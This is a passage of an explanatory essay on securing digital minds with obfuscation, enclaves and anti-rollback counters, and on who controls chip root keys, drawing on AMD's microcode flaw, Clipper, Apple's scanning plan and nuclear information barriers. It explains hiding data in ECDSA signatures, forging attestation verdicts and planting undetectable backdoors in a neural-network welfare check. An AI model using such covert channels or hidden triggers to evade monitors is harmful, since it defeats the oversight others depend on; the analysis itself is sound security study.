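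To protect the home, the resident combines their own program with the home's and applies indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program's inner workings without changing its output for any input. More exactly, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. The resident then hands out the obfuscated program and, Christiano hopes, destroys every unprotected copy.

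Obfuscation applies to a calculation of fixed length, but a life goes on indefinitely. Christiano therefore obfuscates a program, called the controller, that computes one step of the life, and runs it repeatedly. Let S be the mind's current state, E its encrypted and signed form, x the next input from outside, and C the program that runs the mind and the home. The computer's owner supplies E and x, and the controller then does four things.

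1. It verifies the signature on E, using a secret key hidden inside the controller.
2. It decrypts E to get S.
3. It computes the next state and the output: (S_next, output) = C(S, x).
4. It encrypts and signs S_next, and returns it with the output.

The owner stores every state but can't read any of them, and if the owner edits one, the controller rejects it.

The difficulty is that full obfuscation would slow a computation by a factor of around 10^10, by Christiano's estimate. All 10,000 accelerators in the example would together need more than eleven days to give one mind one second of experience. He expects research to reduce the slowdown, though probably not enough to obfuscate a whole person, so he suggests obfuscating only a small controller and using faster methods for the rest. One is homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it and which he guesses might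 end up 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. Another is to let an untrusted computer run the mind and prove to the controller that it did so correctly. He imagines that the proofs could slow the computation by a factor closer to 2 than 100, but they wouldn't hide the mind's thoughts, so the computation would need separate protection. He would not be surprised if the whole scheme slowed the mind by a factor of 2, but he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible.

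| Slowdown | What the example community could run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 minds |
| 10 | 1,000 minds |
| 10,000 | One mind |
| 10^10 | One mind at a millionth of normal speed |

An enclave can do the same job with far less overhead, since the slowdowns measured on GPU enclaves ranged from 1% to 40%. The processor's access rules replace the obfuscation, and the secret key is tied to the chip. However, the mind is then exposed to all the attacks on chips described in earlier sections.

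Both versions share some dangers. An adversary could send the home trillions of malicious messages in search of one that exploits a bug. Christiano thinks this would be fatal with today's software engineering unless the home were extremely simple. Someone could also persuade the resident to hand over their own source code. Residents might guard against this by giving up the ability to read that code, but Christiano suspects that enough persuasion could still get them into trouble, especially if the persuader can rewind them and try again.

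### Why encryption can't stop a rewind

Encryption makes a file unreadable but doesn't stop anyone from copying it. The owner can keep yesterday's encrypted state and give it to the controller again today with a different input. The signature is genuine, and the controller has no memory apart from the files the owner supplies, so it can't detect the repeated step. According to Christiano, no program on an ordinary computer can prevent this.

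An owner could use rewinding to manipulate even a very careful mind. Suppose a mind would reveal a secret in only one of every million versions of a ten-minute conversation. The example community's accelerators could run 1.44 million versions a day at full speed, so its chance of getting the secret on the first day would be

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,440,000 ≈ 76%

The mind would remember only the conversation in which it gave in. Ordinary enclave programs have the same weakness. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker who can return a password manager to an earlier state can keep guessing passwords despite its limit on attempts, and that an attacker who can do the same to a payment program can spend the same coins several times.

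Christiano's remedy is a small tamper-resistant chip that holds a secret key and a counter k. When the chip receives an input x, it signs the pair (x, k) and adds one to k. The mind's encrypted state includes the number of its next step, and the controller accepts an input only if the chip has signed it with that number. The chip can be slow and cheap because it runs no part of the mind. It must store the counter internally because attacks like DDRop can make outside memory return old contents.

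Here are three steps of a mind's life, followed by an attempt to rewind it to the moment before it declined a job.

| | State supplied | Number expected | Input | What the chip signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | E₀ | 0 | A greeting | (greeting, 0) | Accepted, new state E₁ |
| Step 2 | E₁ | 1 | A job offer | (job offer, 1) | Accepted, the mind declines, new state E₂ |
| Step 3 | E₂ | 2 | Some news | (news, 2) | Accepted, new state E₃ |
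| Rewind | E₁ | 1 | A more tempting offer | (tempting offer, 3) | Rejected, because 3 is not 1 |

The chip has now assigned the number 3 to the tempting offer. The mind's latest state, E₃, requires that number, so the community can continue the mind's life only by making the offer next. The mind receiving it will remember that it declined the first one.

The counter stops the owner from trying a different input, but as Christiano describes it, it doesn't stop an exact repeat. The old signature on (job offer, 1) remains valid, so the owner can restore E₁ and run step 2 again with the same input and the same result. The owner learns nothing new, but if repeated runs create additional experience, a cruel owner could inflict the same suffering a thousand times. An enclave can prevent this by adding a fresh random number to each request and requiring the chip to sign that too. An obfuscated program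 can't do this reliably on its own, because it gets all its data from the owner and would choose the same "random" number again after a rewind.

A mind can still copy itself on purpose. To do so, it needs the public key of a second chip, ideally with a certificate from the maker, and it sets the copy to follow that chip's counter. In one design for the welfare check, a separate enclave reruns random minutes of a mind's life, and that enclave would also need this kind of permission.

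The counter also creates risks. If the community extracts the chip's key, it can sign any input with any number and rewind the mind at will. If the chip breaks, nobody can give the mind new input, and a backup doesn't help because restoring it looks the same as a rewind. This second risk matters most where a false alarm can make the case erase its secrets. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in cloud computing with a system called Rebound, which blocks rollbacks unless an agreed policy authorises them. A mind's policy might allow a restart from backup only after an inspector has confirmed that the old chip was destroyed.

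### Doing without the trusted chip

A trusted outsider, rather than the chip, could keep the counter, but the mind would have to wait for the outsider's reply at every new input. Christiano also describes a simpler device that holds two secrets and reveals either one on request, but never both. He thinks it would be somewhat easier to build than general trusted hardware.

Each new input uses up 100 of these devices. The owner supplies the input together with the serial numbers of the 100 devices for the following step, and the controller hashes them into a string of 100 bits. If a bit is 0, the owner must get the first secret from the corresponding device, and if it is 1, the second. The controller continues only when it has all 100 secrets. If the owner later rewinds the mind and tries another input, the new string will differ from the old one in at least one bit, so the owner would need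 both secrets from the same device.

This works only if the owner can't find two inputs that produce the same string, and 100 bits are too few to stop a determined community. With an ordinary public hash function, finding such a pair takes about 2^50 attempts. If each attempt takes 10,000 operations, the example community could find a pair in a second or two, before using either input. Using 256 devices per step would make the search infeasible. But a mind that received one input a second would then use up about eight billion devices a year, so this version suits a mind that rarely receives outside input.

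Christiano's last variant needs no trusted manufacturer and relies instead on the impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state. A small quantum computer holds a combination of two secret values for each of 100 mathematical functions. Measuring a combination yields one value and destroys the other. Before each step, the controller makes the quantum computer change its secrets irreversibly and prove it, so a rewound mind would need secrets that no longer exist.

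Christiano gives this "at least 85% odds" of working, though he calls it much sketchier than the rest and says it would need new ideas. It protects a mind only after the secrets are set up. It also fails against anyone with a quantum computer big enough to run the whole home, and he expects machines with quadrillions of qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) to exist eventually.

Later work on one-shot signatures gives some reason for caution about his odds. A one-shot signing key is a quantum state that can sign one message and is then destroyed. It could replace the counter if each key signed one input along with the public key for the next step. Researchers proposed the idea in 2020, but their security argument contained a fatal bug. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) gave the first construction with a security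 proof that doesn't depend on an idealised model, though it does assume secure obfuscation.

Their keys are enormous. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025), which proposes an alternative, states that the number of qubits in the original key grows with the twelfth power of the security level. At the common level of 128, that is about 10^25 qubits, ignoring constant factors, far more than the quadrillions that would break Christiano's scheme. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) gives an explicit quantum circuit for the signatures but leaves out the obfuscation. It names efficient obfuscation of quantum programs as the remaining obstacle, so for now a mind that wants a single timeline has to trust a chip.

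### Keyfort

Today's enclaves don't guarantee a single timeline. Briongos and colleagues explain that Intel SGX prevents an owner from copying a running enclave's memory or opening its saved files on another machine. But the owner can start any number of identical enclaves on the same machine, and all can open the same saved files. Of 72 SGX applications the researchers studied, 14 were vulnerable to harmful cloning, including three that used counters to prevent rollback. For example, a program that compares its saved state with a counter only at startup can't detect that the owner has later started a second copy from the same file. In nine of the 14 databases in the study, an attacker could show two users different versions of the data. An owner who cloned a mind this way could let two friends visit it and have each talk to a different copy.

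The same team's CloneBuster lets an enclave check for other running copies of itself. It fills part of the processor's cache with data and times how long the data takes to read back. A copy would use the same part of the cache and push the data out, making the read slower. The tool protects enclaves using cache timing, which attackers also use to spy on them.

*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes Keyfort, a system for cars and small connected devices that builds the protection into the firmware. Keyfort extends Keystone, an open-source enclave system for processors based on the open RISC-V design. The firmware records the latest version of each program and refuses to start an older one. It also limits how many copies may run at once, normally to one. Finally, it gives programs counters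 that they can include in their saved states, so that a restored program can tell whether its state is out of date.

When an enclave moves to another machine, the firmware pauses the original before activating the copy, so the two never run at the same time. The state is encrypted in transit with a key that depends on the measurements of both enclaves and a secret used only for that transfer. This takes about 750 lines of code and comes close to what Christiano wants from his chip.

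Wilde and colleagues tested Keyfort with program states from 16 bytes to 1 megabyte. For states up to 16 kilobytes, installing an update interrupted the program for less than 10 milliseconds, and moving it to another machine interrupted it for less than 0.7 seconds. With a 1-megabyte state, a move interrupted it for 3.7 seconds. A mind of 100 terabytes is 100 million times larger than that. If the interruption grew in proportion, moving such a mind would interrupt it for almost 12 years.

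This reflects the small four-core board they used more than the method. The counters take nearly the same time whatever the size of the state. They added at most 1.63% to the time for saving or loading a state of 16 bytes, and less than 0.01% for 1 megabyte. A faster machine could also copy most of a mind in advance and pause the mind only to transfer the latest changes. *Rollbaccine* (2025) already protects the entire disks of confidential virtual machines from rollback by also sending their writes to other machines. In a community, though, the owner could roll back those machines too, unless someone else owned some of them.

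Keyfort would need other changes before anyone used it for minds. If one particular message is lost near the end of a move, it's possible that neither copy will be running afterward, and the firmware raises an alarm. Wilde and colleagues prefer this to the risk of two copies running at once. That choice is reasonable for a car's toll account, but it could kill a mind. They also mention keeping the original until the new copy is confirmed, and most minds would probably accept the small risk of a brief duplicate.

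Keyfort also gives control over moves and updates to an authorised outsider, such as the device's manufacturer, but a mind would want that control itself. An update gives new software access to the old state, so whoever can approve one could put the mind under software that imprisons it. The design assumes that the owner can't break the hardware and that the device has memory that nobody can roll back, and the community would have good reason to test both assumptions.

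### The same walls around a torturer

A sealed home protects whoever controls it, even if that person is abusing the mind inside. Bostrom and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide in a digital world. Someone who wanted to torture a mind could use everything in Christiano's design to hide the abuse, because outsiders would see only encrypted files whether the mind was happy or being tortured.

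The resident of a home is free to run anything on its private computers, which could include a mind it holds prisoner and tortures. A teraflop would be enough to run a human-like mind at a thousandth of normal speed, if its memory fitted, giving the prisoner almost nine hours of experience a year. A resident with a whole accelerator to spare could run the prisoner at full speed. A welfare check that looked only at the resident could miss the abuse, because the resident might be doing well.

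Christiano assumes that the resident writes the home before sealing it. In a community that creates minds, the creator would probably write both the mind and its home. The creator could then build a home whose controls obey a second occupant and seal the new mind inside with that occupant. The counter would keep the victim's life in sequence, the encryption would keep rescuers out, and even a creator who later regretted it couldn't open the home. The community could still cut the power, but that would also end the victim's life.

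The keeper could respond with rules about which enclaves may contain minds. The hardest case for these rules is a host (whoever created the mind and runs its computers) who also wrote the mind's preferences.

### No enclave without a check inside

The keeper could allow a sealed home to run only if its measurement includes the welfare check. The outcome then depends more on how the parties define the welfare floor than on anything in the hardware. If the check measures suffering, the host can't pass just by making a mind that approves of its treatment. Bostrom and Shulman likewise advise against creating minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. But if the parties define the floor in terms of satisfied preferences, the host could pass by creating minds that want only what they already get.

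The check would also have to search the resident's private computers for other minds, including any disguised as ordinary programs. This reduces the privacy that Christiano wants, although only the verdict would leave the home. The keeper could reduce the searching by limiting each home's spare computing power and memory, but a limit on speed alone would still let a resident run a captive mind slowly.

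### An exit signal the host can't block

A mind could have a button that asks the keeper for help. The host owns the network and could cut the connection, so the system would need to treat silence as a request for help. Every hour, the enclave would send an encrypted message of fixed length that means either "stay" or "leave". The host couldn't tell the two messages apart, so it couldn't punish a mind for asking to leave, at least until the keeper acted.

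Leaving is harder than asking because the host would have to send the mind's encrypted state somewhere else, and it could refuse. The mind could at least pause itself, as in Christiano's home, because the host can't compute its next moment without the enclave. Hourly signals for 10,000 minds could also reveal up to 240,000 bits a day to the keeper, compared with 10,000 for daily verdicts.

A host who wrote the mind's preferences can defeat the signal without blocking it, by creating a mind that never wants to leave, however much it suffers, or one that believes everywhere else is worse. A host who wanted to harass the keeper could create contented minds that constantly ask for rescue. The signal also has to work for every mind in the home, and a prisoner whom the software doesn't recognise as a mind wouldn't have one. The signal is still useful for a mind with ordinary preferences whose suffering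 the check has missed, and for a mind that came from outside the community.

### Consent to being sealed

The keeper could also require a mind's consent before anyone seals it in, but a host could easily satisfy that rule by designing a mind that welcomes being sealed in. *The Elysium Proposal* imagines a similar case, in which an AI wants to hurt a man called Steve but may create only minds that enthusiastically consent to being created. The AI therefore designs a mind that would eagerly consent and would then suffer in ways Steve finds horrific.

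Consent means more when it comes from a mind the host didn't design or alter. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes to it after seeing their effects. For example, a person who entered the community as a brain scan could leave an unedited copy with the keeper. If the host later altered the person and claimed that the person wanted to be sealed in, the keeper could wake the copy and ask. The counter would have to allow this second timeline in advance, and the copy would need a safe home of its own. This safeguard wouldn't work for a mind the host designed from scratch, because there would be no earlier version to ask.

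## Who holds the hardware keys today, and what could they do with them?

The welfare check and a mind's private home both rely on chips whose secret keys were created by somebody else, today usually Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Each company certifies its chips' keys, signs their firmware and publishes the data that outsiders need to verify an attestation. Somebody would have to do the same for the community's 10,000 accelerators, and the keeper is the obvious candidate.

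### Where the keys come from

Intel puts two secrets into the fuses of each SGX processor, one of which is the provisioning root key. According to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, Intel generates the provisioning root keys at random in a secure offline facility and stores copies in databases.

The other secret, the root seal key, protects data that enclaves store on disk. When a customer called essencejay asked on Intel's support forum who else might know it, the reply was that Intel burns the key into the fuses and then deletes every trace of it from its own systems. Morphisms describes a key made inside the processor, which would be safer because nobody outside Intel can confirm that Intel deleted the key.

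Servers with several processors need shared keys, which the machine creates when someone assembles it. Intel explains that the machine then sends these keys, encrypted, to Intel's registration service. The service checks each processor against a database of genuine chips and issues certificates for the whole machine. So Intel still receives a copy of the shared keys, although these keys alone can't unlock an enclave's stored data.

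AMD's online service issues the certificates for its chips' attestation keys. The service can certify a chip for firmware the chip has never run, so AMD presumably keeps the fused secret from which those keys are derived, or something derived from that secret. NVIDIA gives each H100 its own identity key and certifies that key. Both companies outsource chip manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, so more than one company may be able to see a secret as it is written into the fuses.

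A customer can verify attestations on its own computer but still needs data from the chip maker. Intel supplies certificates, lists of revoked keys and information about which firmware to trust. It requires a subscription for the certificates. Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of this technology to accept.

### What a keeper could do with the root

A keeper that held the root keys alone could certify a key for an accelerator that doesn't exist and use it to sign a "fail" for a mind that doesn't exist. The keeper reads the verdicts itself, so it would have no reason to forge one unless other communities demanded proof before letting it intervene. A forged "fail" could then justify an invasion.

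The community knows how many accelerators it owns, so if the keeper had to publish every certificate, the community could point to one issued for an extra machine. But a keeper that had retained copies of the factory secrets wouldn't need an extra certificate, because it could sign as a machine the community owns. The community could respond to a forged verdict by showing the genuine "pass" for the same mind and hour. The contradiction would prove that something was wrong, but not who was lying, since owners can steal keys too.

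The keeper could also sign firmware that leaks. The earlier limit of one bit per verdict counts only the message, and a signature can hide much more. Gustavus Simmons described such hidden channels in the 1980s. In ECDSA, the signature method that TEE.fail attacked, the program picks a secret number k for each signature. Anyone who knows the signing key d can work k out again:

k = s⁻¹(z + r·d) mod N

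The keeper's firmware could make the signing key d predictable and set k, the number meant to be random in each signature, to a scrambled version of the data the keeper wants. Each "pass" would then carry about 256 hidden bits, which nobody without d would notice. A disk-encryption key would leak in one verdict instead of 256, and 10,000 verdicts a day could carry 2.56 million bits instead of 10,000.

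The community can prevent this particular leak by requiring a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, as one common form of RSA does. If it then verified each signature before forwarding it, nothing could be hidden in the choice of signature. It could also delay an update until it had read the source code and compiled it. But the keeper rejects chips with outdated firmware, so a community that delayed too long would stop producing valid verdicts.

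Revocation is a less selective power. The keeper could make all 10,000 accelerators unverifiable at once by adding their chip model to a revocation list. If a missing verdict counts as a "fail" and the accelerators need daily licences, every mind would stop within a day. The community would be certain to notice, and other communities could see the revocation too if the list were public.

A slower method would be harder to prove. Intel issues a new certificate for each processor after a microcode update that fixes a security problem. A keeper in the same position could declare the old version unsafe, then take months to issue the new certificates and blame a backlog. The community could document the delay but would have no way to make the keeper issue them sooner.

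The keeper's last power is to decide which measurement counts as the agreed welfare check. The community still loads the software, so it can refuse to start a version it hasn't approved, but the keeper can reject any version other than the one it chose.

### How AMD's signing power escaped

These powers don't always stay with the company that is supposed to have them. In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that they could make its processors accept microcode the researchers had written. Google's advisory, as reproduced by Openwall (2025), dates AMD's fix to 17 December 2024 and the public disclosure to 3 February 2025.

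inks' *AMD* (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the processors used an insecure hash function to validate signatures. Google gave the details in *Zen and the Art of Microcode Hacking* (2025). Each update contains a public key along with its signature. The processor hashes that public key, compares the result with a stored value to make sure the key is AMD's, and then uses the key to verify the signature.

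For the hash, AMD had used CMAC, which is secure only as long as its own key stays secret. All the affected processors had the same CMAC key, so anyone who extracted it from one chip had it for all of them. The key was also an example from a NIST publication. With it, the researchers could construct different public keys with the same hash as AMD's. They kept trying until they found one whose private key was easy to calculate, and then used that private key to sign whatever they liked.

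Their demonstration made the processor's random number instruction always return 4. An enclave that relied on this instruction alone would generate a predictable secret for its connection to the keeper and a predictable key for signing verdicts. The community could then read the inspection schedule and sign its own passing verdicts. Loading the false microcode requires administrator privileges on the host machine, which the community already has.

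Google demonstrated the flaw on Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. AMD (2025) added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors only on 7 April, nine weeks after the disclosure, so a keeper that switched to Zen 5 in February would have been trusting chips that were also vulnerable. Owners can confirm the fix by checking the version numbers in their attestations.

Thieves can also take signing keys directly. In 2023, attackers who had broken into the computer maker MSI published private keys that MSI used to sign firmware. Some were for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot that permanently stores the fingerprint of the accepted key in the hardware, so MSI couldn't simply replace those keys on machines it had already sold.

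### Could a government compel a chipmaker?

A government might try to use a maker's powers without stealing anything. Techzine reports that the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 (RISAA) explicitly covers hardware manufacturers, and that the United States can therefore use secret orders to make Intel and AMD cooperate with its intelligence agencies. RISAA amended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies compel "electronic communication service providers" to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad.

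The statute adds to the definition any other "service provider" with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that may do so. It exempts businesses that are mainly hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants, but doesn't mention hardware manufacturers. A company that only sells a processor has no obvious access to it afterwards. Intel's certificate service handles keys, not its customers' messages. A company that remotely manages customers' machines would come closer to meeting the definition.

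The claim in Techzine goes too far, but the new definition is broad enough to justify some worry. In April 2024 the Justice Department promised the Senate that it would apply the definition only to the type of company whose court case had prompted the change, but the statute does not include that promise. The orders are also secret, so outsiders might never learn how the government interprets the definition.

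Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill. A community counting on such a law to expire might have to wait another year for protection.

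A clearer precedent for compelled signing is from February 2016, when a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software without the usual limit on password guesses so the FBI could unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew its request in March after finding another way into the phone. No higher court decided whether a government can force a company to sign software that weakens its own product.

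Experts interviewed by Techzine disagree about how well a computer's owner can guard against a chip maker that cooperates with a government. Intel and AMD processors contain a small separate computer that runs beneath the operating system. John Goodacre, a professor of computer architecture, warns that on Intel machines this computer's network traffic appears to a firewall to come from the host. Aurélien Francillon, a security researcher, compares the separate computer to a back door in a room inside a castle, which an attacker can use only after getting past the walls.

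A community could isolate its accelerators more strictly than an ordinary company could, because they need to send very little to the keeper. It could put a simple device of its own between the accelerators and the outside world, and let through only verdicts of fixed length at fixed times. This would block a firmware leak that used ordinary network traffic, whoever ordered it, but it wouldn't stop firmware from forging verdicts or switching machines off.

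If a keyholder were beyond the authority of every government, none could order it to sign an update that leaks data, but no court could stop it from choosing to sign one either.

### The H20 and location checks

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a hidden control would help hackers and hostile states. He rejected a comparison with the "find my phone" feature because that is optional software that the user controls.

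The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA had no practical way to prove that none existed. Testing can find a hidden function only if a test happens to trigger it, and the function might respond to just one 256-bit number. Like China, the community would be unable to rule out a backdoor, and it would have less freedom to act. China could tell its companies to buy other chips, whereas a community whose minds already run on the keeper's accelerators would first have to move those minds.

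The American proposals have advanced slowly. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version didn't require companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and accepted existing security practices. By November, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the options were inspections, sworn declarations, or signals that a chip sends when it goes online.

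The industry's trade group had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed his account.

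Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that the proposals were still before Congress and might become part of the defence bill. Infobae reports that the Chip Security Act would let companies find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which each advanced processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Whoever issued those licences would have a power to revoke much like the keeper's.

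NVIDIA has begun checking the location of its chips before the law requires it. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps customers monitor their chips' performance. On 30 November 2026 it made the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA will use the tool to verify the identity and location of hardware during US government inspections, and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

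TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program that only reads data and sends it to a service run by NVIDIA. On newer chips it also uses cryptographic attestation. The program is open source, so customers can inspect what it collects, and it isn't the hidden kill switch that China's regulator had asked about. But Reber described the software as optional, and for foreign neoclouds it no longer is. In less than a year, NVIDIA's performance-monitoring tool had become a way to enforce export rules.

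### When a check starts looking for something else

A welfare check could drift in the same way. The cryptography proves which program ran, but people decide which program to require.

The United States tried to build government access into hardware with the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves. Every call began with a 128-bit field that contained the call's key, encrypted so that the government could recover it. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if the field passed a test.

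Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around this in 1994. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, he explained that the test relied on a checksum of only 16 bits. A random field therefore had a one in 65,536 chance of passing, and a caller could keep trying fields until the chip accepted one. At 38 milliseconds per attempt on the prototype he tested, this took about

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

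on average. The caller then had the government's own strong encryption, and the field was useless to investigators. The delay made this awkward for live calls but mattered less for stored messages. The plan had failed by 1996, after years of opposition from industry and civil liberties groups and very weak demand.

A modern signature has too many bits to guess, so a community couldn't copy Blaze's method. The politics of Clipper are more relevant. The government presented the chip as voluntary, but internal papers that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained in 1995 showed that the FBI and other agencies had concluded it would work only if the law required approved encryption everywhere. A keeper might also start with a voluntary welfare check, find that the worst communities didn't volunteer, and ask for a ban on every other chip.

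Apple's plan of August 2021 was closer to a welfare check, since it would have examined private data on the owner's device and reported only certain results. An iPhone would have compared fingerprints of photographs being uploaded to Apple's cloud storage with a list of known child abuse images. Apple could have viewed matching pictures only after about 30 matches. To prevent one government from adding other material to the list, Apple said it would use only entries supplied by child safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. It also promised to refuse demands to search for anything else.

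Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the fingerprinting program and made two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 its head of user privacy and child safety wrote that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Blaze was also one of the 14 security experts who wrote *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), which argues that a scanner on a device gives its operator access to data that encryption would otherwise protect. Changing the list of targets is technically easy, so only policy would stop the operator from adding political material. Users couldn't detect such a change because the list has to stay secret. Criminals could also adapt their files to avoid a match.

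European governments have argued over the same idea since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed orders that could make messaging companies search for child abuse material, even in encrypted services. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states' position, which took until November 2025 to agree, dropped compulsory scanning and kept voluntary scanning, but provided for the Commission to reconsider the compulsory version later. A community that defeats an extension of the welfare check could likewise expect to face the proposal again.

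Unlike Apple's list, the welfare check contains nothing illegal, and the community can read all of it. That helps if the check is ordinary code with a few clear rules. But if it is a trained neural network, reading its billions of numerical settings won't show what it responds to. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can add a hidden trigger that nobody can find by testing its answers.

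Suppose the keeper replaces the network with one that also fails any mind that has helped plan resistance to the keeper, and describes the change as better detection of pain. Each verdict would still be only "pass" or "fail", but on the first day the keeper would receive 10,000 verdicts that also depend on whether a mind had helped plan resistance. It could then seize the minds that failed and say it was rescuing them.

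The community could run both versions of the check on the same saved minds and look for changes in the verdicts that the announced improvement doesn't explain. The check only reads the minds' saved states and doesn't run them, so this would cause no extra suffering. The comparison would reveal a crude change, but it could miss a hidden trigger that responds only to a pattern none of those minds contained.

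The community could also demand that the keeper never combine a security fix with a change to the test, and that it announce any such change 90 days in advance. This would give the community time to investigate and object. But if the old test was missing some form of pain, the 10,000 minds would live a total of almost 2,500 years under it before the better version took effect.

If the community still refused, it could keep running the old check and publish the results. Other communities could then see that its minds had passed the agreed check and that only the keeper's new version had not been run. But a keeper that held the root alone could stop certifying the old version, and if it also issued the accelerators' licences, the minds would stop running during the dispute.

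## Could control of the roots of trust be shared?

Governments have faced much the same dispute over nuclear disarmament since the early 1990s. When a country promises to dismantle a warhead, an inspector wants to confirm that the sealed container in front of her holds one. She could check with a radiation detector, but its readings would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The host country fears that the inspector will learn those secrets, while she fears that the detector has been rigged to give false results. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton researcher, says in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

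### A box with two lights

Engineers' answer is an information barrier, a closed device that compares the detector's readings with criteria both sides have agreed on and shows only a green or red light. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that both sides have to check the device. The host has to certify that no secret can get out, even if the device breaks down. The inspector has to authenticate it by making sure that the light reflects a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch.

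Some barriers test attributes, such as whether the container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium. Others compare the readings with a template recorded from a genuine warhead, which inspectors might pick at random from deployed weapons. Comparing against a template works with simpler detectors and takes minutes instead of hours, but somebody has to guard the template because it contains secrets too. The welfare check would be an attribute test, with the welfare floor as its threshold.

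An information barrier doesn't need a signing key, because the inspector stands beside it and watches its light. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) even advise each side to accept no secret keys or sealed components from the other. A keeper that receives verdicts from far away can't follow this advice, since only a secret key connects a verdict to a chip. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, and PNNL, a US national laboratory, observes that the host and the inspector generally both want correct results. This doesn't hold for a community that mistreats its minds, because it wants a false result.

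Even with that advantage, almost 30 years of research had produced no information barrier, to Kütt and Glaser's knowledge, that a host would allow near its nuclear warheads and an inspector would also trust.

### What Britain and Norway learned

In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began designing a barrier together. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports that they built one prototype in each country from the shared design, using ordinary commercial parts. The device deletes its readings as soon as it has shown its light. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. Afterwards, she may be able to examine every module except the one that processed the data.

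The two countries tried out both prototypes in June 2009, with their roles reversed. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland that was dismantling a bomb, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. British inspectors followed the containers through the building. The prototypes worked, but the host supplied all the equipment for the high-security area. The inspectors didn't authenticate that equipment during the exercise, and authentication is the step that would matter most to the keeper.

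Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes another exercise, held in Britain in 2010. The Norwegian inspectors learned so little about the building and the containers that they couldn't rule out a faked measurement. Even a fully trustworthy box would not have solved this problem, just as a genuine enclave can't detect every false input from a community.

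In 2012 the team measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. By 2015 the device could determine in a laboratory whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above a threshold. The team had written its program in both a high-level programming language and assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. The two governments still called the device a research tool and expected difficulties using it on real inspections.

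They also distinguish trust from confidence. Two states that trust each other very little can still be highly confident that they would detect cheating. The keeper and the community need that kind of confidence, since neither has much reason to trust the other.

### Who has the machine last?

Even if the host and the inspector design the device together, they still have to decide who may handle the finished device last. If the inspector does, the host worries that she has added a transmitter, and if the host does, the inspector worries about a switch. MacArthur and colleagues suggest making several identical copies. The host certifies all of them. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home and dismantle, so she never needs to touch the copy that was exposed to the secrets.

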